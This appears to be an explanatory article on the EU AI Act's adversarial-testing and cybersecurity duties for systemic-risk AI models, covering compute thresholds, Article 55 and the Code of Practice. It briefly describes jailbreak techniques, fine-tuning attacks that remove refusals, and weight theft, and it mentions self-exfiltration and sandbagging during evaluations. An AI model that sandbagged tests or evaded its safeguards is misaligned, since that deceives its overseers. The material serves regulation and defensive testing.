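# Adversarial testing and cybersecurity duties for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk under the EU AI Act

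## Which AI models does the EU treat as posing systemic risk?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its rules concern AI systems, which are finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models underneath chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. Providers of the most capable of these models must also attack their own models in tests, reduce the models' large-scale risks, and protect the models against theft. The legal name for such a model is a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", or systemic-risk model for short. The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the providers through its AI Office.

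The EU classifies general-purpose AI models largely by their training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train them. A model of this kind consists of billions of numbers called weights (the law mostly calls them parameters), which determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens, which are pieces of text about the size of a short word, and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions.

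### The legal definitions

Article 3 of the Act, which the European Commission publishes on its AI Act Service Desk, defines the key terms. Point 63 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently do many different tasks, and can be built into many kinds of downstream product, however its provider distributes it. The definition excludes models used only for research or prototyping before any market release. Point 64 defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed what the most advanced general-purpose models have shown. Point 65 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread "at scale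 across the value chain". The value chain is the line of companies from the model's developer to the sellers of products built on it.

In its press release *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the European Commission gave examples of the harms it has in mind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control over AI, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

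None of the three definitions contains a number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give one for deciding which models count as general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with one billion parameters typically takes about 10^23 FLOP. The criterion is only indicative. For example, a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

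A company that makes its model available in the EU, whether for download, through an API or inside an app, has the same duties wherever it is based. The guidelines also count some internal use as placing a model on the market, where a company runs the model for processes essential to a service it provides to others.

### The compute threshold

Article 51 classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the figure the guidelines use to identify general-purpose models.

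A provider can estimate where its model falls with a formula that the European Commission gives for large language models of the ordinary "dense" type, in which every token passes through all the parameters:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting roughly two operations per parameter for each token when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the training program works out how to correct the weights. Take a model with 200 billion parameters and a training set of 10 trillion tokens:

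6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP

This model is just above the threshold. The guidelines also allow compute to be calculated from hardware use, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the share of that speed achieved. Using the guidelines' figures for Nvidia's H100 chip (a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, half of it achieved), training the example model would take about 6.7 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for four weeks.

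Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so the true figure for the example could be anywhere from 0.84 to 1.56 × 10^25, on either side of the threshold. Whether a model near the threshold is counted as above it therefore depends largely on the provider's own calculations. Under the guidelines, providers should document their assumptions.

The compute total includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of private synthetic training data, including discarded samples. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100. The total excludes evaluations, red-teaming and failed experiments. In distillation, where one model is trained to imitate another, usually larger one, the provider may also leave out the compute used to train the "parent" model. A distilled model can therefore inherit much of its parent's ability and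 still stay below the 10^25 threshold.

The Commission concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for capability, but a provider can calculate it before the model exists and can be tested. The JRC (2025), the Commission's in-house research centre, gathered experts from around the world to work on how to categorise models, and one of their six reports deals only with compute thresholds.

The bar for high-impact capabilities rises as the best models improve, but the presumption relies on a fixed threshold of 10^25. A model that was among the world's best when it crossed that threshold in 2023 would not be today. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act (secondary legislation that the Commission itself adopts) when technical progress makes this necessary. The official text as of 27 July 2026 still has 10^25. Until the threshold changes, the mismatch has to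 be corrected one model at a time, through the procedure in Article 52.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition, or of it becoming known that the model will. Companies allocate compute long before a large training run begins, so the Commission expects them to estimate the compute before the run and to notify it then if the estimate is above the threshold. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute use for the rest of the model's life.

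With its notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, but it bears the burden of proof. The obvious argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with actual or forecast benchmark results. Under the guidelines, the provider cannot argue that the model is safe because of its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with strong safeguards still poses the risk, and that the safeguards are part of how the provider meets its duties. This seems right, because testers have often defeated safeguards that developers thought sound.

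A provider that files arguments must still meet the duties until the Commission accepts those arguments. After that, the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. The criteria are in Annex XIII, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces in its guide to the Act. They include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. The Commission must establish that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so a distilled model with modest compute and strong abilities could qualify. The provider of a designated model can request a reassessment no sooner than six months after designation, and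 only if it has new reasons.

### What changes for a model in this class

Article 53 requires all providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training content. For systemic-risk models, Article 55 also requires providers to evaluate the model with adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Article 53 paperwork, unless the model poses systemic risk.

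A safeguard is any measure that limits a model's harmful behaviour or misuse. For example, developers train models to refuse certain requests and run separate programs, often called classifiers, that scan inputs and outputs and block dangerous ones. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. An attacker might present a forbidden question as fiction, put it in code, or split it into parts that look innocent. This requires only an ordinary user account, not access to the model's weights.

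In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker trains the model further on examples chosen to undo its refusals, until it no longer refuses. Anyone who holds the weights can do this, and some companies sell fine-tuning as an online service, which gives attackers a more limited way to do the same. Anyone who holds the weights can also run the model without its classifiers. Theft of the weights is therefore a safety problem as well as a commercial loss, because the thief can remove most safeguards.

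Adversarial testing means deliberately probing a model, before and after release, to find out what it can be made to do. Red-teaming, in which people or automated programs play the attacker, is one form of it. According to Recital 114, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the testers may work for the provider or independently of it, and the evaluations should take place above all before the model first reaches the market. Evaluation continues after that. The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with the large pre-training run, the first and biggest stage of training, and to include everything the provider later does to the model.

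### Companies that modify another company's model

The Act does not specify when a company that fine-tunes a model it did not make becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it becomes one only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative criterion is that the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, which is 4 × 10^24 FLOP for the 200-billion-parameter model above. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is one third of 10^25 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and one third of 10^23 FLOP for any other.

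A company that modifies a systemic-risk model enough to pass this threshold takes on the full set of duties for the modified version, starting with notification. If the original is an ordinary general-purpose model, the company's duties cover only the modification. The Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications would reach the threshold.

Fine-tuning attacks use far less compute than the one-third threshold. Training the example model on ten million more tokens takes 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the original run, and could be more than enough to remove its refusals. The guidelines justify the one-third figure because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effect of such large modifications, which suggests that small, foreseeable ones, including attacks, belong in the original provider's own risk assessment. One could still argue that removing a model's safeguards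 is itself a significant change in systemic risk, whatever the compute, since the figure is only indicative.

### Dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for the first year. It says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that providers already had to comply during that time. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine began on 2 August 2026. Under Article 111, providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

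An updated version of an early-2025 model may also keep that last, longer deadline, because the European Commission applies it to such models "throughout their entire lifecycle" and defines a model broadly enough to include later versions that the same provider develops from the same pre-training run.

In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the Act but did not change how it classifies systemic-risk models. The Commission's consolidated text flags every Omnibus amendment and shows none in Articles 51 and 52. The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for systems inside regulated products. It also changed the supervision of companies that provide systemic-risk models. The CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026) explains that the AI Office now has sole responsibility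 for overseeing AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. A company that makes both a model and the chatbot that runs on it therefore has one supervisor for both.

### How many models and providers

Article 52 obliges the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. In general statements, the Commission has described the number vaguely, as "a handful of companies" in the question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) and a "small number of providers" on its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, named OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples.

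The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published by the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients. That count includes providers of general-purpose models of every kind, so it is a rough ceiling on the number of providers with systemic-risk models. About ten such companies would be consistent with this evidence, but that number is a guess.

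Models are harder to count than companies, partly because developers often don't disclose their training compute. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks models above 10^25 FLOP, has had to look for lesser-known ones by searching public leaderboards for scores at least as good as those of the weaker models known to exceed that threshold. The legal count will also be lower than the number of product names, because the Commission treats several releases from one pre-training run as a single model.

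The number of qualifying models will grow if the threshold stays the same. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of qualifying models or raise the threshold over time.

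## What does Article 55 require, and how can a provider show that it complies?

Article 55(1) sets out four extra duties for providers of systemic-risk models in about 140 words. The Act defines hardly any of the key terms in these duties, including "adversarial testing", "state of the art" and an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, which it leaves undefined. Recitals 114 and 115 give some guidance on what the legislators meant, although recitals are not binding on their own. Annex XI lists what the provider must document.

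### The duty to test

Point (a), in the copy of the Act on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A test protocol is a written procedure that sets which tasks testers give the model, how many attempts they make and how they score the answers. Companies that follow the same standardised protocol can compare their results. The "state of the art" requirement changes over time, since a model that resists the jailbreaks of 2024 may be vulnerable to those of 2026.

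These demands are hard to meet together because committees take years to agree on a standard, and attackers keep finding new jailbreaks in the meantime. Neither Article 55 nor its recitals specify a protocol that would be sufficient. Annex XI to the Act requires providers to describe their evaluation strategies and results on the basis of available public protocols and tools, "or otherwise of other evaluation methodologies". A provider that finds no suitable public protocol can therefore write its own, as long as it documents its criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations.

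Evaluation must include "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model", so a provider cannot rely only on ordinary benchmarks, in which nobody tries to trick the model. Annex XI requires a detailed description of the measures for internal or external adversarial testing, but only "where applicable". Because Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory for every systemic-risk model, this qualification probably refers to the choice between internal and external testers. The entry does not mention findings, but the Annex also requires evaluation results, and adversarial testing is part of model evaluation. The AI Office can request this documentation, so it should be able to see which attacks worked as well as how the provider tested the model.

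The testing must aim at "identifying and mitigating systemic risks", which narrows the duty considerably. It covers a jailbreak that produces usable instructions for a nerve agent, but not one that makes a chatbot swear. Because the aim includes mitigation, a company that finds and documents a serious vulnerability but changes nothing has hardly tested for the required purpose.

### Risks and incidents

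Under point (b), providers must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether in the development, marketing or use of the model. Because this includes development, the duty begins before anyone outside the company can use the model. An unreleased model may already be dangerous if someone steals it or if it has broad access to the company's computers. Recital 114 mentions governance processes, monitoring after release and cooperation with companies further along the value chain as ways to assess and mitigate these risks.

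Providers must mitigate systemic risks but need not eliminate them, and the Act does not set a level at which the remaining risk becomes acceptable. Under the Code, each signatory defines that level for itself. CSET points out that signatories must at least do so in advance, so that they cannot loosen their criteria when a release date approaches.

Point (c) requires providers to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems: a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission extends this definition in its guidelines to any incident or malfunction of a general-purpose model that directly or indirectly leads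 to such an event. It also counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, including theft of a model's weights and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of the provider's control.

A provider needs to start keeping records before an incident occurs. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, explains that the relevant information is often spread across many places and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company notices the harm. It adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

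### Cybersecurity, and where jailbreaks belong

Point (d) requires providers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. For high-risk AI systems, Article 15 instead requires an "appropriate" level. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) considers whether the different word means a different standard. In their dictionary senses, "adequate" means good enough, while "appropriate" means right for the particular situation, which may require more. A lower standard for general-purpose models would make some sense, because their providers cannot foresee every use. But the two words may be interchangeable, since Recital 115 uses both in one sentence, and the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions of the Act use a single word for both.

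Nolte and colleagues leave the question to future standards. A single level seems more likely, because all the official language versions have equal legal force and a distinction missing from so many of them can't have much legal significance. Either way, the required protection depends on the risk. The European Commission's text of *Recital 115* refers to measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved".

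That recital also lists what cybersecurity protection should take into account: accidental leakage of the model, unauthorised releases, "circumvention of safety measures", cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. A jailbreak circumvents a model's safety measures, and Nolte and colleagues read the phrase as covering jailbreaks. On this reading, resistance to jailbreaks falls under both the testing duty in point (a) and the cybersecurity duty in point (d). It is also one way to mitigate risks under point (b).

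The overlap matters because point (a) obliges the provider to look for jailbreaks, while point (d) obliges it to ensure a level of protection against them. A provider that tested thoroughly but released a model that was still easy to jailbreak might satisfy point (a) and would have trouble satisfying point (d).

"Circumvention of safety measures" is better read as including jailbreaks by ordinary users, not only what an intruder does after getting hold of the model. The recital lists unauthorised access and theft separately, and it refers to "malicious use" as well as attacks. The narrower reading has some support, because the protections the recital suggests are conventional information security measures, namely securing the weights, algorithms, servers and data sets, and controlling access to them. None of these stops a person with an ordinary account from jailbreaking the model with a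 prompt. The Code deals with jailbreaks mainly through safety mitigations and keeps security mitigations for theft, leakage and unauthorised access. That division is sensible for engineers, but it does not change what Article 55 covers.

### What the text leaves open

The Act sets no maximum share of attacks that may succeed and no minimum amount of red-teaming. A provider that finds that a fifth of its testers' attacks succeed may well have met the testing part of point (a), if it used up-to-date methods and documented the result. Whether it may release the model depends on what the successful attacks could lead to and what other obstacles an attacker would face, which are covered by points (b) and (d). If the Act did set a maximum share, a provider could lower its own share by choosing attacks that are easy to block.

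It is also unclear what the provider has to test. Article 55 requires testing of "the model", but many safeguards, such as classifiers and the software that suspends abusive accounts, are in the system around it. Testing the model alone would miss these safeguards and make the product look less protected than it is. Testing the finished chatbot would include them, but would reveal little about what happens when another company builds the same model into a product without the classifiers.

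Annex XI requires a description of the system architecture where applicable, which suggests that the legislators meant providers to consider it. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues is more explicit. It concerns models, not AI systems, but signatories accept that they should consider the system architecture, other software that may foreseeably incorporate the model, and the computing resources available when the model runs. A provider can therefore count its classifiers toward compliance, provided that it also considers customers who will not use them, which could be every customer if the model's weights are downloadable.

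### The contrast with high-risk systems

Article 15 sets similar but much more explicit requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those that decide on university admissions or assess creditworthiness. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and must withstand attempts by outsiders to alter their use, outputs or performance. The Article names the attacks that technical solutions must address where appropriate, including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a mistake. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the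 development of benchmarks.

Article 55 requires cybersecurity protection but does not mention "robustness". Machine-learning researchers use that word both for resistance to deliberate attack and for steady performance when conditions change by accident, for example when a hospital's new X-ray machine produces slightly different images. Nolte and colleagues show that the Act treats resistance to attack as part of cybersecurity and uses "robustness" only for accidental changes. Article 55 therefore covers jailbreaks but has no general rule against unreliability. A systemic-risk model that performs badly on noisy data breaches it only if the weakness creates a systemic risk.

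Nolte and colleagues suspect that the omission has to do with the difficult political negotiations over general-purpose models. Another reason may be that a general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to measure errors against, whereas the provider of a system for assessing creditworthiness can count how often it gets the answer wrong. When a company builds a high-risk system on a general-purpose model, both sets of requirements apply. For now, only the vaguer requirements for general-purpose models are in effect, because Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

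### How adversarial testing entered the Act

The Commission's original proposal of April 2021 did not address general-purpose models. Nolte and colleagues found that it already treated resistance to attack as part of cybersecurity, whereas the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI had placed it under "technical robustness and safety".

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, midway through the legislative process. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a negotiating position with duties for what it called foundation models, including extensive testing and evaluation with the help of independent experts. In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules and proposed self-regulation through codes of conduct. The political agreement of December 2023 was a compromise that put light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones, including adversarial testing, on those with systemic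 risk. The dispute is probably one reason codes of practice have a large role in the final Act.

### Three routes to compliance

Under Article 55(2), a provider can show that it complies by following a code of practice or a harmonised European standard. A provider that does neither must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, *Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a general-purpose model that conforms to such a standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers, once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard. The Commission explains that this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so the authorities have to show that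 the product does not comply.

No harmonised standard exists for Article 55, and none seems to be in development. The Commission has asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including robustness and cybersecurity, but the ones in development are for high-risk AI systems. Those standards have missed their original deadline of 30 April 2025. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the two bodies adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed drafts. After a standard is published, the Commission must review it before a reference to it can appear in the Official Journal. If the Commission requests standards for general-purpose models and they are late or inadequate,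 it can adopt common specifications itself.

In its guidelines, the Commission expects a provider that relies on means other than the Code to report its measures to the AI Office and show how they ensure compliance, for instance with a gap analysis that compares them with the Code's measures. Such a provider may also receive more requests for information, and for access so that the Commission can evaluate the model, because the AI Office will know less about how it works.

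### What a signature is worth

That leaves the Code as the main way to show compliance, and commentators have disagreed about its legal effect. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers a "presumption of conformity", meaning that regulators will assume that a provider who follows it complies with the Act. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* that the Code does not provide legal certainty, because following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

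The law firm is right, because Article 55(2) lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance but attaches the presumption of conformity only to harmonised standards. The Commission's guidelines make the same distinction, and its page on standards calls the presumption "unique to harmonised standards". The Code's first objective also includes a warning that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission can therefore still find that a signatory has not met Article 55, even if it has followed every measure, and following the Code does not shift the burden of proof to the Commission.

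CSET's description captures everyday supervision more accurately. The Commission says it will focus on monitoring whether signatories follow the Code. When it sets a fine, it may also treat commitments that a provider has carried out as a mitigating factor. These advantages depend on how the Commission uses its discretion.

Under Article 55(2), providers may rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard is published. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. A revised text does not automatically bind existing signatories, but the European Commission will invite them to sign it. A signatory can withdraw at any time. The Commission can approve the Code through an implementing act, which would give it "general validity within the Union".

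### How independent experts wrote the Code

The AI Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the Code, and nine of them wrote the Safety and Security Chapter. They include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, including having no financial interests in the matter, and also sought a balance of gender and geography. The process began in July 2024 and had more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders and governments. The European Commission counts over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

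The chairs published three drafts before the final version. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) had 16 commitments for providers of systemic-risk models. The final chapter for these providers has ten, partly because some commitments were merged. For example, the third draft had a separate commitment to assess risks along the model's whole lifecycle, which is now part of the commitment on the Framework, the document in which a signatory describes how it manages systemic risks. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* gives a total of twelve commitments for the whole Code, which leaves one each for transparency and copyright.

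The third draft of the Code contained no key performance indicators, and its chairs told readers not to expect any in the final version. They had refined the reporting commitments instead. Their drafting principles give a reason to be cautious about numerical indicators. Measures should withstand attempts at circumvention, and the chairs tried to achieve this partly by avoiding unnecessary proxy metrics. The Code therefore, like Article 55, has no general score that outsiders could use to check whether a model is robust enough. Signatories have to justify their own criteria, and the AI Office has to judge the justification. It can do so using a principle in the Code, in which signatories recognise that they will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

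The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but the final version came out on 10 July. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance* reports that on 1 August the Commission published its opinion that the Code meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office promised that, for the first year of the duties, it would treat signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith.

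### Who has signed

As of 9 September 2026, the European Commission lists 21 signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Many of the rest are smaller firms, such as the German image-model developer Black Forest Labs, and most of these probably have no model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Companies without a systemic-risk model can choose whether to sign the safety chapter, and the list does not show which of them have done so. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories to keep their application of the Code consistent.

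xAI signed only the Safety and Security Chapter. When it announced this in July 2025, it said that it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach. It has to demonstrate compliance with the transparency and copyright duties by other means. With xAI's signature, all four companies that CSET named as having systemic-risk models (OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic) are using the Code for their Article 55 duties.

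Meta is the best-known company to refuse to sign the Code. PPC Land, a digital marketing news site, reported its decision in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act. No large Chinese developer, such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, is on the list of signatories either, but this does not necessarily mean that they have refused, because there is no deadline for signing.

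The Commission says that the Code creates no new obligations and extends no existing ones. Formally that is correct, since nobody has to sign it. But Meta's complaint has some substance, because the Code is far more detailed than the 140 words of Article 55, and the Commission also uses it to judge companies that don't sign. Meta declined to sign, but if it has a systemic-risk model on the EU market, the gap analysis the Commission suggests would still involve comparing its measures with the Code one by one.

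## How does the Code turn adversarial testing into a procedure?

Before putting a new systemic-risk model on the EU market, a signatory must identify the model's risks, then analyse each one, then decide whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds mitigations and repeats the process. The Code's Safety and Security Chapter, published by the European Commission, sets out these steps in its first five commitments. The signatory uses adversarial testing during this process to measure what the model could do for an attacker who had removed its safeguards, and to check whether the safeguards hold.

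### The Framework

A signatory company must first have a Framework that covers all its models. Under Commitment 1, the Framework sets out which levels of risk the company accepts and why, and roughly what mitigations it would need at each level. It must also include a forecast of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. The forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, as long as the company states its assumptions. If anyone outside the company, such as a government, has a say in release decisions, the Framework must explain how.

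The company must formally approve the Framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission about its model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. After release, the company reassesses the Framework every 12 months, or sooner if something undermines it, such as a near miss involving a similar model or a new attack that weakens its safeguards. The reassessment also covers whether the company followed the Framework and, if not, why.

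Companies were writing documents like this before the Code existed. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies that have published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In 2024, METR found that every policy it studied used capability thresholds, for example for help with developing biological weapons. METR has also released a public-domain template, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which draws mainly on the Code and is written from the perspective of a hypothetical developer.

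### Identifying the risks

Commitment 2 requires every signatory to assess four risks, whatever it thinks of its own model:

- **CBRN:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents much easier to bring about, or much worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
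- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The last of these risks has no equivalent on the list of catastrophic risks in SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, according to a comparison in *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for the staff of AI companies. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025) found that no company's framework covered all four risks comprehensively when the Code came out. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control.

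The signatory must then look for other systemic risks of its model. It starts from five broad types of risk (to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole) and a long list of examples, from major accidents and discrimination to the concentration of power. A risk stays on its list if it meets the Act's definition of systemic risk. Speed, irreversibility and the possibility that a few people could do disproportionate damage all count in favour of including a risk.

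This two-part structure came out of a disagreement during drafting. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), participants disputed whether to concentrate on extreme risks or to give equal attention to others, such as those to fundamental rights. Under the resulting compromise, the four compulsory risks are mostly traditional AI safety concerns and hardly cover fundamental rights. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation, still counts it as a strength in its analysis *GPAI Code of Practice* that providers must consider fundamental rights when they identify risks. However, a signatory that examines discrimination and concludes that it is not a systemic risk of its model need not test for it under the Code, whereas it cannot exclude a compulsory risk such as biological weapons in this way.

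Companies have to consider where a risk comes from as well as what it is. The Code's list of sources includes a model's capabilities, its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do, such as using tools). It also includes "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails", so companies have to consider weak safeguards from the start of the assessment, well before anyone tests a finished product.

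### Scenarios, evidence and estimates

For each risk on its list, the signatory writes scenarios of how the harm could come about. A scenario might describe who the attacker is, what they already know, and at which stage the model would help. The Code lets the signatory decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them. These choices matter because the tests must later match the abilities of the attackers in the scenarios. A signatory that describes only unskilled attackers can run weaker tests.

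Commitment 3 covers the analysis. The company gathers information that doesn't depend on its model, from sources such as scientific literature, incident databases and expert interviews. It evaluates the model, using methods such as benchmarks, red-teaming and human uplift studies, in which researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. Some testing must be open-ended so that testers can follow up unexpected behaviour. The company then traces how the model could lead to harm, which the Code calls risk modelling, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is.

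AI Frontiers regards the modelling and the estimates as a major advance because companies typically only compared test results with capability thresholds. A model's score on a biology test captures only part of the risk, which also depends on how many people would want to misuse the answers and what else they would need. But the Code accepts very rough estimates, even a single word such as "moderate", which two companies could easily use to mean different things.

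Most of these steps must use methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". The Code's glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. It defines best practice as the methods that providers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at the time. A signatory therefore can't defend an outdated test on the grounds that its competitors also use it.

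### Testing what the model can do

A well-trained chatbot refuses most dangerous requests. If it refuses every question on a hazardous biology exam, it scores zero, and testers learn nothing about what it could tell someone who gets past the refusals.

The Code deals with this through elicitation, the technical work of bringing out the most a model can do. Measure 3.2 requires the evaluations, and Appendix 3.2 sets the minimum effort for them. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the misusers in the relevant scenario. They can give the model more computing time for each answer, better prompts, tools, or scaffolding, which is software that lets a model work through a task in many steps. They can also fine-tune it, as an attacker might, but to measure what it can do. Many developers keep a "helpful-only" version that they never trained to refuse, which saves testers much of the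 work.

The tests must also match how customers will use the model. If the company plans to sell it as a coding agent with access to a computer, testing it in a plain chat window would understate the risk.

A model may also deliberately perform worse when it is being tested, which researchers call sandbagging. Signatories must use techniques that reduce the chance of this. This requirement is awkward because a test that a model has successfully sandbagged looks just like a test of a weaker model.

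Article 55 leaves it unclear whether providers must test the model without safeguards or the product with them. Signatories to the Code have to look at both, because under its glossary "model" in risk assessment generally covers all the versions that together make up the risk, including the most advanced ones, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and the ones in wide use.

All evaluations in the full assessment must meet a standard that the Code calls high scientific and technical rigour, which has three parts:

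- **Internal validity** means that the result is accurate within the test. Testers need enough samples, must keep the test questions out of the training data, and should repeat the test under different conditions and read the transcripts.
- **External validity** means that the result is a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. The company can support this by documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.
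- **Reproducibility** means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

These requirements suit benchmarks better than human red-teaming. A benchmark is easy to repeat, but an attacker doesn't work through a fixed list of questions. A skilled red-teamer improvises, which is more realistic but harder to reproduce, because a second red-teamer may never have the same idea. Publishing the details would help others check the work, but it would also help attackers. The Code partly addresses this problem by letting signatories show reproducibility through a secure release of data and code to the AI Office.

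### Risk tiers and the safety margin

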